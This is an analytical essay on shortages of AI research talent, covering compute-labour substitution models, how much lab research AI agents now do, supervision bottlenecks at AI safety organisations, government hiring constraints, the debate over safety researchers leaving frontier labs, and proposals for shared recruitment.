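The labs' training programmes also suggest that the shortage is narrow. OpenAI was taking only about 30 residents a year in 2025, and Anthropic offers no internships. A company that couldn't fill ordinary research posts would have good reason to expand such schemes, which cost much less than hiring from rivals. But a lack of experienced supervisors may be limiting these schemes, as it limits the fellowships.

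### Would more researchers help without more chips?

Researchers usually need chips to test their ideas. If all the chips are in use, another researcher can still help by choosing better experiments or finding ways to run them with less computing power. How much this helps depends on how well people can substitute for computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs:

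F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is computing power for research, and L is the labour of human or AI researchers. The weight γ sets how much computing matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily computing and labour can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing per researcher.

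When σ is below one, the two inputs are complements, and a lack of chips eventually makes additional researchers almost useless. When σ is above one, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for a lack of chips. When σ is exactly one, the formula simplifies to K^γ × L^(1−γ), which *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) used.

For an example, measure K and L so that both equal one today, which makes F equal one as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models, so let γ be two-thirds. Now hold K at one and hire more people. With a low elasticity of 0.5, the formula becomes

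F = 1 / (2/3 + 1/(3L))

and with a high elasticity of 2 it becomes

F = (2/3 + √L/3)²

| Number of researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 times as many | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 10 times as many | 1.43 | 2.15 | 2.96 |
| 100 times as many | 1.49 | 4.64 | 16.00 |

With the low elasticity, a lab can never raise effort to 1.5 times today's level by hiring more people, but with the high one, hiring can raise effort without limit.

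For ordinary hiring, though, the elasticity makes little difference. Doubling the number of researchers raises effort by 20% to 30% in every column and raises the lab's costs by a third. Spending the same extra money on a third more people and a third more chips would raise effort by a third. The elasticity matters much more if AI supplies the equivalent of ten or a hundred times as many researchers.

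More effort doesn't bring an equal gain in progress either. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the speed at which algorithms improve is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. λ is at most one because people who work in parallel sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, 20% more effort speeds up progress by only about 10%.

### Two estimates from the same data

Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at how far labs responded by using more computing per employee. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations in all. If w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of computing, a lab that minimises its costs will choose

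ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

The slope of that line gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On this estimate, researchers can replace computing quite easily.

But as a lab's AI models grow, it needs larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. A second version of the model replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research computing divided by the computing it uses to train its AI models. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory the elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is close enough to zero that the difference could be chance. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

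Which of these estimates to use depends largely on whether a small experiment can substitute for a large one, which isn't clear from the data. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how a lab divided its computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year. Epoch AI, a research institute, later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. If the ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the results wouldn't change, but they could if the ratio changed over time. The headcounts also include product and operations staff.

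Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest an experiment in which labs randomly vary how much labour and computing power their teams get. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

OpenAI's researchers appear to have more experiments to run than their chips can handle. In August 2026 new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model, and in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to work on other models, though that work may have been less valuable.

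Anthropic spent nearly three times as much on computing as on staff in the first half of 2026. The ratio for research alone may differ, because the computing bill includes the cost of serving customers and the staff bill includes lawyers and sales staff. If research spending splits two to one between computing and researchers, as in the example, and the lab is minimising its costs, then 1% more computing adds about twice as much research effort as 1% more researchers.

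### How much of the research do AI systems do?

In November 2026 OpenAI published measurements of how its researchers work with AI agents. It estimated that the agents completed nearly half of the tasks delegated to them without anyone stepping in (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
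| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement. Success varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

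The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices the company charges customers, up from just over $600 in mid-August. That comes to about $550,000 over 230 working days, though running its own models costs OpenAI less. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day. Agents also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

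OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, so each is about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and a team might manage without its junior members for three months but miss them later.

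METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure by experiment how much AI speeds up research. The pilot study in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It also used a single task with a clear score, the kind that suits AI best.

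METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

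If AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the earlier example, a lab with a fixed number of chips and an elasticity of 0.5 couldn't achieve that however many researchers it added. With an elasticity of 2, it would need nearly four times as many. METR's result still doesn't rule out an elasticity of 0.5, because agents do more than act as additional researchers. They also make programs run faster, which in effect gives the lab more chips, and Anthropic was buying more chips throughout.

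The amount of code people write is a poor measure of these gains. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the rest of the work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the new code is worth less, perhaps because people test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

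### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

AI agents still do little of the high-level planning at OpenAI. Researchers there complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI asked them about, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

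*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' research taste on 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score 50% on average, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is barely better than guessing. Wang (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found that they did no better. Two scored near chance and one below it, although models had become much better at carrying out research over the same period.

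Cunningham and colleagues report a more favourable result published by Anthropic, which found that Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. Models may be better at choosing the next step in a project than at judging whether the project is worth starting. The experts in TASTE may also share preferences that have little to do with whether a proposal would succeed. A stronger test would have models and people choose between proposals, then carry out all the proposals to see which worked.

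### Fewer juniors or more people to direct AI?

If AI agents can carry out experiments but can't reliably choose them, labs should need fewer people to run experiments and more people to direct that work. The effect on total demand for researchers depends on how many more projects labs take on.

Suppose a project needs 70 hours of human work to run experiments and 30 to choose and check them, and AI cuts the 70 hours to seven. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a lab's stock grows that fast and each project still needs the same amount of computing, the lab can run 3.3 times as many projects after a year.

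| Hours of human work | Before AI | With AI, same number of projects | With AI, 3.3 times as many projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | 70 | 7 | 23 |
| Choosing and checking them | 30 | 30 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 122 |

In the last column, the lab needs a third as much of the work that juniors used to do and more than three times as much direction. This result depends heavily on projects staying the same size. The computing used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the stock of chips. If projects grew 4.5-fold, the lab would run fewer of them than before and need only 27 hours of human work.

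Checking agents' work may take more time than the example allows. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The Rundown AI expects that labs may similarly have to spend more time replicating and reviewing candidate improvements as agents produce more of them.

Junior posts fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hiring, which fits the example, but the company may still be hiring as many juniors as before, or more. If its staff grew steadily by a factor of 2.7 a year, it was hiring about four times as fast in mid-2026 as at the start of 2025, and 9% of the later hires would be more people than 27% of the earlier ones. Juniors would then lose out mainly when growth slows, though some machine-learning managers already report hiring fewer people because of AI.

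Some support work is disappearing too. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its office hours to work on other improvements.

How long labs will need people to direct the research depends partly on how strongly better AI speeds up the next round of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. On their rough figures, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI over a period in which its models improved by 16 points, which works out at

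4^(1/16) − 1 = 9% a point

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If they are right, accelerating progress still required more people, more chips or both. But the effect seems to be growing, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

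Labs that hire few juniors today may have trouble finding people to direct research later, since most researchers learn which experiments are worth running by running them. But these labs may expect not to need those people. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or 2033. A lab that believes these forecasts has little reason to pay for that student's training, but it will need more experienced researchers if the forecasts are wrong.

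## Can safety groups and governments hire the people they need?

Many safety groups say they are already short of people to direct research, a problem the labs may also face in a few years. These groups are nonprofits, institutes and small companies that study the risks of AI from outside the labs. They get plenty of applications from able juniors but have too few people to supervise them. Government bodies want many of the same researchers and generally pay much less than the labs do.

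### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks and government. According to MATS Research, technical organisations lacked senior people who could supervise others, which limited their hiring even when they had the money. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality drops.

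Employers had therefore become extremely selective. They mostly wanted experienced researchers who could set their own agenda and contribute at once. A few of the larger organisations had room for more people, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

When supervision is scarce, a bad hire is a serious problem. The interviewees relied most on having worked with a candidate themselves or on a recommendation from a colleague whose judgment they trusted, ahead of degrees, interviews and even published papers. Ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Newcomers with no contacts in the field are therefore at the same disadvantage as lab applicants who have nobody there to refer them.

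MATS distinguishes three kinds of people. Iterators quickly run experiments within an existing line of research, connectors open up new lines, and amplifiers manage projects and turn research into practice. Employers most wanted iterators at the time, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the experiments.

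Labs also need engineers to build safety methods into their products. An engineer who reduces a model's harmful output has to avoid making it worse at coding or following instructions, and nobody can practise this outside a lab. The work requires years of software engineering experience, so labs mostly fill these posts from their existing staff. Fellowships are better preparation for the labs' safety research posts.

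### How scarce supervision limits hiring

Suppose a research lead can spend ten hours a week on supervision, and a new junior needs five hours while an experienced researcher needs one. The lead can take on only two juniors, however many good ones apply, and an unsuitable junior would take half of the lead's supervision time for months. So a slightly less brilliant candidate who can work alone may be the better hire.

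The effect on the whole field builds up over time. Let S be the number of supervisors, each looking after m juniors who need T years of training. The field then has room for

mS / T

new juniors a year. If a share f of trained juniors become supervisors and a share q of supervisors leave each year, the number of supervisors grows at a yearly rate of

mf / T − q

A hypothetical field with 200 supervisors, each training two juniors at a time for two years, has room for 200 new juniors a year. If a quarter of those juniors become supervisors and 10% of supervisors leave each year, the field gains 50 supervisors and loses 20, so the number of supervisors grows by 15%. If 4,000 people apply, 5% get in. If a publicity campaign doubles applications, the field still takes 200 and the acceptance rate falls to 2.5%.

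Small changes in the number of supervisors, or in how many juniors each can train, matter much more. If labs hired away another 30 supervisors a year, the field would stop growing. If someone else took over enough of the supervisors' work for each to train three juniors, the field would have room for 300 newcomers a year and the number of supervisors would grow by 27.5%.

The model also shows that if every organisation hires only people who need no training, nobody trains the next supervisors. Yet hiring this way is sensible for a single organisation, which might otherwise train a junior hire for two years and then lose them to a lab.

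### How reliable are the interviews?

MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study. The report doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and did fewer interviews about policy work than about technical research. Nearly every employer would like experienced people who need no help, so hiring managers saying they want such people is weak evidence of an unusual shortage. Figures on how long senior posts stay open, and at what salary, would be stronger evidence.

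MATS also has an interest in the answer. Its report concludes that fellowships play a crucial role in hiring, and asks readers for donations. But the central finding is less convenient for MATS, which trains many juniors, because the employers said they already had plenty of them. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, the reader was told that nobody had expressly checked.

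Employers disagreed about how long to observe candidates. Several wanted more time, because a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce little research but let them assess four or five times as many people. A short trial may identify clearly unsuitable candidates, but it seems a poor way to measure independence, the quality employers said they needed most.

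Another suggestion was for mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take little effort, and it could help a good fellow whose mentor doesn't know the employer personally. But a programme looks better when its fellows get jobs, so its mentors have a reason to rate them generously. Employers would learn little from the evaluations unless some fellows got poor marks.

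### Managers, security staff and grantmakers

The April 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* looked at a wider range of jobs and also found senior researchers scarce. Its sections on research depend heavily on MATS, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its author had been in the field for four months and said many of the available sources were outdated or unreliable.

Research managers were particularly hard to find. They keep projects on schedule and help junior researchers with everything except the hardest scientific questions, which lets a supervisor take on more people. A good manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so organisations could look for candidates in other sciences or in industry.

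Security specialists protect models from theft and test whether attackers can misuse them. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours runs a job board for people who want to do good with their careers, and nearly half of the lab posts on it called for security skills. Few programmes train people for this work. AI models have become very good at finding software flaws, which could reduce the need for some specialists or leave the others with far more flaws to fix.

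For policy work, employers reportedly want experienced political operators and people with both technical knowledge and an understanding of government. The evidence is thin, because the most comprehensive public source the review found dates from 2023 and the newer data are unpublished. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make rules. They thought people learn this mostly by working in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices and agencies instead of giving them policy projects to do alone.

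Small organisations also have trouble finding someone to run their operations. Some openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Finance and legal staff can come from any industry, but a head of operations at a small safety group needs both management experience and knowledge of the field, and most candidates have only one. If the post stays empty, the group may be unable to hire several researchers because nobody has time to recruit, pay and manage them.

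Employers may be making this shortage worse by looking in too few places. The review said there were almost no pools of experienced "fieldbuilders", people who recruit and organise others, outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the reviewer explained that such people exist but are hard to find as a group. Another reader pointed to the environmental and labour movements, which have their own networks and have been recruiting and organising people for decades. The problem seems to be connecting employers with these people, and a recruiter who knew those movements could probably help.

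Between 30 and 60 grantmakers worldwide decide which AI safety projects to fund, and they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each handles $5 million to $10 million on average. Some say they pass up promising projects because they lack time to examine them. Their number is growing. The funder Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, tripled. But Anthropic has now gone public, which a review expected to bring in far more money than the field could manage.

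People disagree about whether grantmakers need long experience. 80,000 Hours suggests learning a field thoroughly first, but some people at Coefficient Giving started soon after graduate school. One grantmaker defended hiring juniors by arguing that an experienced safety researcher would usually do more good by staying in research. That is reasonable if juniors can learn on the job to recognise good projects, but otherwise their mistakes will affect the organisations they fund.

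New programmes aim to fill some of these gaps. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list of ways into the field for outsiders, recently added a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and a course in Washington for technical people moving into policy. It also added the Anthropic Residency, a paid research post of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Programmes for senior people could relieve the shortage of supervisors faster than another fellowship for beginners, if the participants stay.

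### How many people work on AI safety?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the AI safety field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers that year. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) is an earlier count by the same author.

| Type of work | 2022 | 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
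| Other work, such as policy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The author listed known organisations in a spreadsheet and estimated the number of people at each, which takes a lot of judgment. For example, the Leverhulme Centre had 21 research fellows, but the figure suggested in the discussion of the earlier count was five because many of them also worked elsewhere. A list also misses organisations its compiler doesn't know about, and readers of the 2025 count named some that the author had never come across. Part of the apparent growth could therefore come from a more complete list.

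Still, the field would have room for everyone now in training only if the count were far too low. More than 2,000 people may complete safety fellowships in 2026, about twice the number who worked in the whole field a year earlier. At 40% growth, the field would add about 440 posts in a year. Some fellows will return to their degrees, and others do two fellowships or already work in the field. But unless hiring has sped up a great deal, most fellowships can't be placing close to 80% of their alumni in the field, the share MATS reported for its pre-2025 participants.

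We also can't tell from the count whether 1,100 is enough. Any claim of a social shortage requires a goal and an estimate of the work needed to reach it. Someone who thinks one safety researcher for every ten people building stronger models is enough will arrive at a different number from someone who wants independent tests of every major model before its release.

### Government posts

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department. Both test frontier models. The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises companies that make general-purpose models. Much of this work requires people who understand how labs train and test their systems, and many of those people could work at a lab instead.

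In 2025, AISI advertised salaries of £65,000 to £145,000 for researchers and engineers, including an allowance for technical skills. That is high for the British civil service, but OpenAI's British arm spent about £2.3 million per employee that year, nearly 16 times AISI's top rate. Most American federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, about a sixth of what Anthropic now spends per employee. Government bodies can still attract people who want to serve the public or shape regulation, and these people may not compare salaries closely.

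Pay is one obstacle to hiring, and job requirements are another. According to the April review, some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and policy staff usually have to live near Washington or Brussels. US federal agencies generally hire US citizens, and the EU AI Office mostly hires EU citizens. Many leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so a citizenship rule probably excludes a large share of the people with the right skills.

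By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, and the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in all, including lawyers and economists. AISI can evidently recruit specialists on civil-service terms. But a headcount doesn't show how many posts are vacant, how many candidates declined offers or how long recruits stay. Some move on to labs. Jasmine Wang, for example, led a team at AISI and returned to OpenAI in 2025, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

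Fixed pay scales can make a shortage last. In Arrow's formula, k is how quickly an employer raises pay when it can't find enough people. A lab can improve an offer overnight, but a public body may have to wait for a new pay settlement. Until then, its k is close to zero, and every increase in its need for researchers adds to its vacancies.

New laws could increase that need quickly. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If it led to ten evaluators at each of six companies, the 60 people needed would equal a tenth of all the technical safety researchers in the 2025 count, and many of the others would be ineligible because of their citizenship. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is long enough to hire 60 people and teach them how an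 agency works, but not to train a researcher from the beginning.

Evaluators inside a company would also be easy for the company to hire. They would work every day with people earning several times as much, and the lab would see how good they were. An evaluator who hopes for a job offer may go easier on the lab, and one who accepts an offer leaves the government with an empty post and no one who knows that lab's systems. Higher pay would help with both problems. So would a waiting period before evaluators could join a company they had inspected, though this might put off some applicants.

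### Should safety researchers leave the labs?

The groups that can't find senior people could recruit them from the labs' safety teams. A public argument over whether those people should leave began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

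A month later Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, called on researchers who put safety first to quit the frontier labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Bengio argues that safety work at the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to release. Each lab says it has to build powerful AI first because its rivals would be less careful. Bengio rejects this, arguing that no company is ready to build it safely.

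Bengio acknowledges that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for a competitor of sorts, LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It received CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He therefore has an interest in the matter, but LawZero also gives people who follow his advice somewhere to work.

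The philosopher Joe Carlsmith moved the other way. He left Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, to help Anthropic define how its model Claude should behave. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less confident of this than he would like. He also thinks a person can do good at a company that does harm overall, so the effect of the person's own work matters more than the company's overall effect. He argues that employees can help slow AI down, for instance by getting their company to share evidence of danger or support regulation.

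#### Who would take the job instead?

Halberstadt (2026) argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* that refusing a safety post achieves nothing because plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In Halberstadt's view, someone just as good will take the job, and that person won't care about the risk of human extinction.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because a lab that finds an equally good replacement loses little safety work when a researcher goes elsewhere. Suppose a researcher would do ten units of useful work a year at a lab, or seven at an institute with fewer chips and no access to unreleased models. If the lab's replacement does nine units, the lab loses one and the institute gains seven, for a net gain of six. If the lab can find only someone who does two units, it loses eight and the institute still gains seven, for a net loss of one.

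So people who are easy to replace have the most reason to leave, unless the institute could have filled its post with someone equally good. Halberstadt argues more convincingly that a replacement who doesn't worry about extinction may spend the time patching faults in today's models, while a worried researcher would look for methods that might still work on much stronger ones. That may be true of some posts, but many applicants for safety jobs presumably apply because they are worried.

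The example also leaves out the objection that safety work at a lab may speed up AI, in which case some of those ten units would be harm.

#### What can people say from inside?

Coxon's resignation got a lot of attention partly because two senior colleagues backed it up while staying at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and wrote that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs had called for tools to deliberately slow AI development. People took these warnings seriously because they came from current employees of the labs, but Hubinger and Marks might not have spoken up that week if Coxon hadn't resigned.

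How freely staff can speak depends on the employer. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith agreed with the company that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from writing publicly. He admits that owning shares in the company and spending every day with its staff could still change his views.

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they said they had followed the working norms of the time, which included drawing on independent safety organisations, and that their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They also denied being the source of a leak. This is their account, and it is disputed. If the fear they describe is real, the argument that insiders can raise the alarm is weaker at OpenAI than it was.

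Researchers who leave AI companies can speak more freely but have less access to information. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that the political will to slow AI is unlikely to emerge while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. METR can show that independent checks are possible, but it still depends on the companies for information and for permission to publish it. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's November assessment. A law that gave outside evaluators a right to the information they need would strengthen the case for leaving.

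#### Preparing for a pause or for a race

Part of the disagreement is about what will happen to AI as a whole. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes two plans. In Plan A, governments agree on a global pause. In Plan C, the race continues, and the leading companies that take alignment seriously use any lead they have to make their systems safer before rivals catch up. Alexander uses "SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", to mean the view that these companies should stop at once and their employees should quit, whatever anyone else does. Alexander supports trying for a pause, but thinks that emptying the safety teams of the most careful companies would be disastrous if the attempt fails.

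Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a pause may not happen and that the world should prepare for that, but argues that this doesn't mean any particular person should stay at a lab. Mowshowitz thinks a few more resignations might help bring about a pause without much damage to the companies' safety work, and could even help Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) says the plan amounts to speeding up because "we are the good guys", the same reasoning used by people who openly want their own country to dominate AI.

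Mowshowitz's distinction between one resignation and many seems right. If five of a lab's 100 safety researchers left, the lab could probably still carry out Plan C, and those five might double the senior staff of a small institute. If 90 left, the lab might not be able to carry it out. Nobody can say how many departures it would take for the harm to outweigh the benefit, and the answer depends on how likely a pause is.

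Even people who disagree about Plan C can worry about having so many safety researchers at one company. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of them, and admits that he added to the problem by joining. He says this concentration encourages groupthink and makes people reluctant to criticise the company. Chandar and Frazier, who turned down the labs to stay in universities, similarly argue for keeping expertise outside the companies.

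Independent groups and governments would need money to hire researchers who left the labs. If each cost CAN$500,000 a year including computing, LawZero's CAN$300 million would pay for 120 people for five years. The groups would also gain supervisors. In the invented field described earlier, each supervisor could take on one new junior a year, so 50 senior researchers from the labs would open places for about 50 more juniors every year.

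## Would coordinated recruitment work better?

Fifty new places for juniors could attract thousands of applicants, many of whom would also apply to several other groups and answer much the same questions each time. Proposals to coordinate some of this recruitment range from a shared application form to a national project that gathers hundreds of researchers at one site. A shared form saves time, while a joint matching round affects which applicants join which groups. Headhunting famous scientists is meant to bring new people into the field, whereas a national project would mostly move people who already work at the labs.

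### Sharing applications and rejected candidates

In *What happens after the career advice*, Anaeli V. describes spending six months applying for dozens of operations jobs, mostly at groups that work on AI governance and biosecurity. At the end of 2025, at least five organisations were hiring for similar jobs, and their forms asked nearly the same questions with different word limits. If 300 people apply for each job and spend half an hour on each form, the five forms take up 750 hours of applicants' time before anyone has an interview. Anaeli V. proposes a profile that candidates fill in once. Employers could add their own questions and, if the candidate agreed, short comments on past work tests.

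Many application forms already ask whether the organisation may share the application with others. Anaeli V. always agreed but never heard from anyone as a result. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, however, received several invitations to apply for jobs this way.

People have been trying to build something more reliable since at least 2022. That year Charles He proposed a shared application for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much of AI safety. According to *Brief Presentation and Considerations for an EA Common Application*, a grantmaker offered salaries of nearly six figures for a staff of three, and access to its own pool of candidates. The prospective founder then withdrew for personal reasons. Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers once for many employers, closed in 2023. Its former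 head of product concluded that hiring habits are extremely hard to change, even when most people dislike them.

A recruitment firm looked into a common application again in 2025 and surveyed several dozen organisations. About 20 said they would use one, at least for operations jobs, but most would still advertise their own posts and put candidates through their own process. The firm estimated that shared applications and screening would save the organisations between 500 and 1,350 hours a year in total, which was less than the time needed to run the system. Counting applicants' time, which the estimate leaves out, could reverse the result, since applicants may spend 750 hours on five posts alone. But an easier form also attracts more applicants to assess, including many who don't suit any of the jobs.

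Passing on only the strongest rejected candidates would be cheaper. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that people who narrowly miss a place at one programme could go straight to interviews at another. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* suggests that fellowships write references for these candidates. Horizon, which runs a career accelerator for policy work, already invites its best rejected applicants to a workshop in Washington, at its own expense, and puts them on lists for employers. GovAI's *Talent Program Manager*, a job advertisement from an AI governance research centre, mentions a referral pipeline that the new manager might expand.

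The largest attempt so far is Talent Commons, a database of programme participants and job applicants that Kairos (2026) is testing with several other organisations in the United States. Kairos is a nonprofit that helps newcomers enter AI safety, and it has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Candidates can see their full profile, add to it or leave the system. Kairos hopes the database will later support a single application for several research programmes. It has good reason to want one, because its mentoring programme, SPAR, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier.

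Not all other groups knew about the pilot. In *Someone needs to fix talent in AI Safety, Please*, Akshyae (2026) sketched a very similar tool and offered the code to anyone who would take it on. A reader then told Akshyae that Kairos was already testing one.

MATS had 63 such people on its waiting list in summer 2026. If its other cohorts are similar, that makes about 190 a year, including any who later get a place. Some fellowships leave places empty, and filling one from such a list increases the number of trained researchers. If the other programmes are full, the list only changes who gets in.

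### When does a joint matching round help?

*Reforming talent acquisition processes within EA* proposes that several organisations together hold one competitive hiring round with a single general application. They would admit as many people as there were jobs and give each person the job that fitted best.

American hospitals have run a much larger round since 1952. Before that, they competed for medical students by making offers earlier and earlier, until some students were agreeing to jobs about two years before they began, when neither side knew much about the other. In 1945 the medical schools agreed to hold back transcripts and references until a fixed date. Hospitals then began setting very short deadlines for replies, because a hospital that waited ten days for a refusal might lose its next choice to another hospital. In 1949 the medical schools' association proposed giving students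 12 hours to decide, and the hospitals' association rejected even that as too long.

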